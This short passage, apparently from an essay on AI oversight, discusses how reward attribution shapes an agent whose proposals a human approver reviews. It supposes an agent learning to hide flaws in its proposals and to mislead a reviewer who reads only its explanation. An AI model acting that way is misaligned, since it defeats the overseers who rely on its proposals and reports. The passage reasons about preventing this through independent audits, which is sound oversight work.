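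The attribution rule affects what the agent learns. If it were penalised only for errors the approver misses, it would have no reason to avoid bad proposals that the approver catches. Penalising it only for rejected proposals would reward it for hiding their flaws. A better rule would base the reward on whether the proposal was bad, whatever the approver decided. A company could check a random sample of proposals against evidence the approver didn't have, such as test results or the customer's later reply. A second reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation would not be enough, because the agent could learn to mislead that person too.
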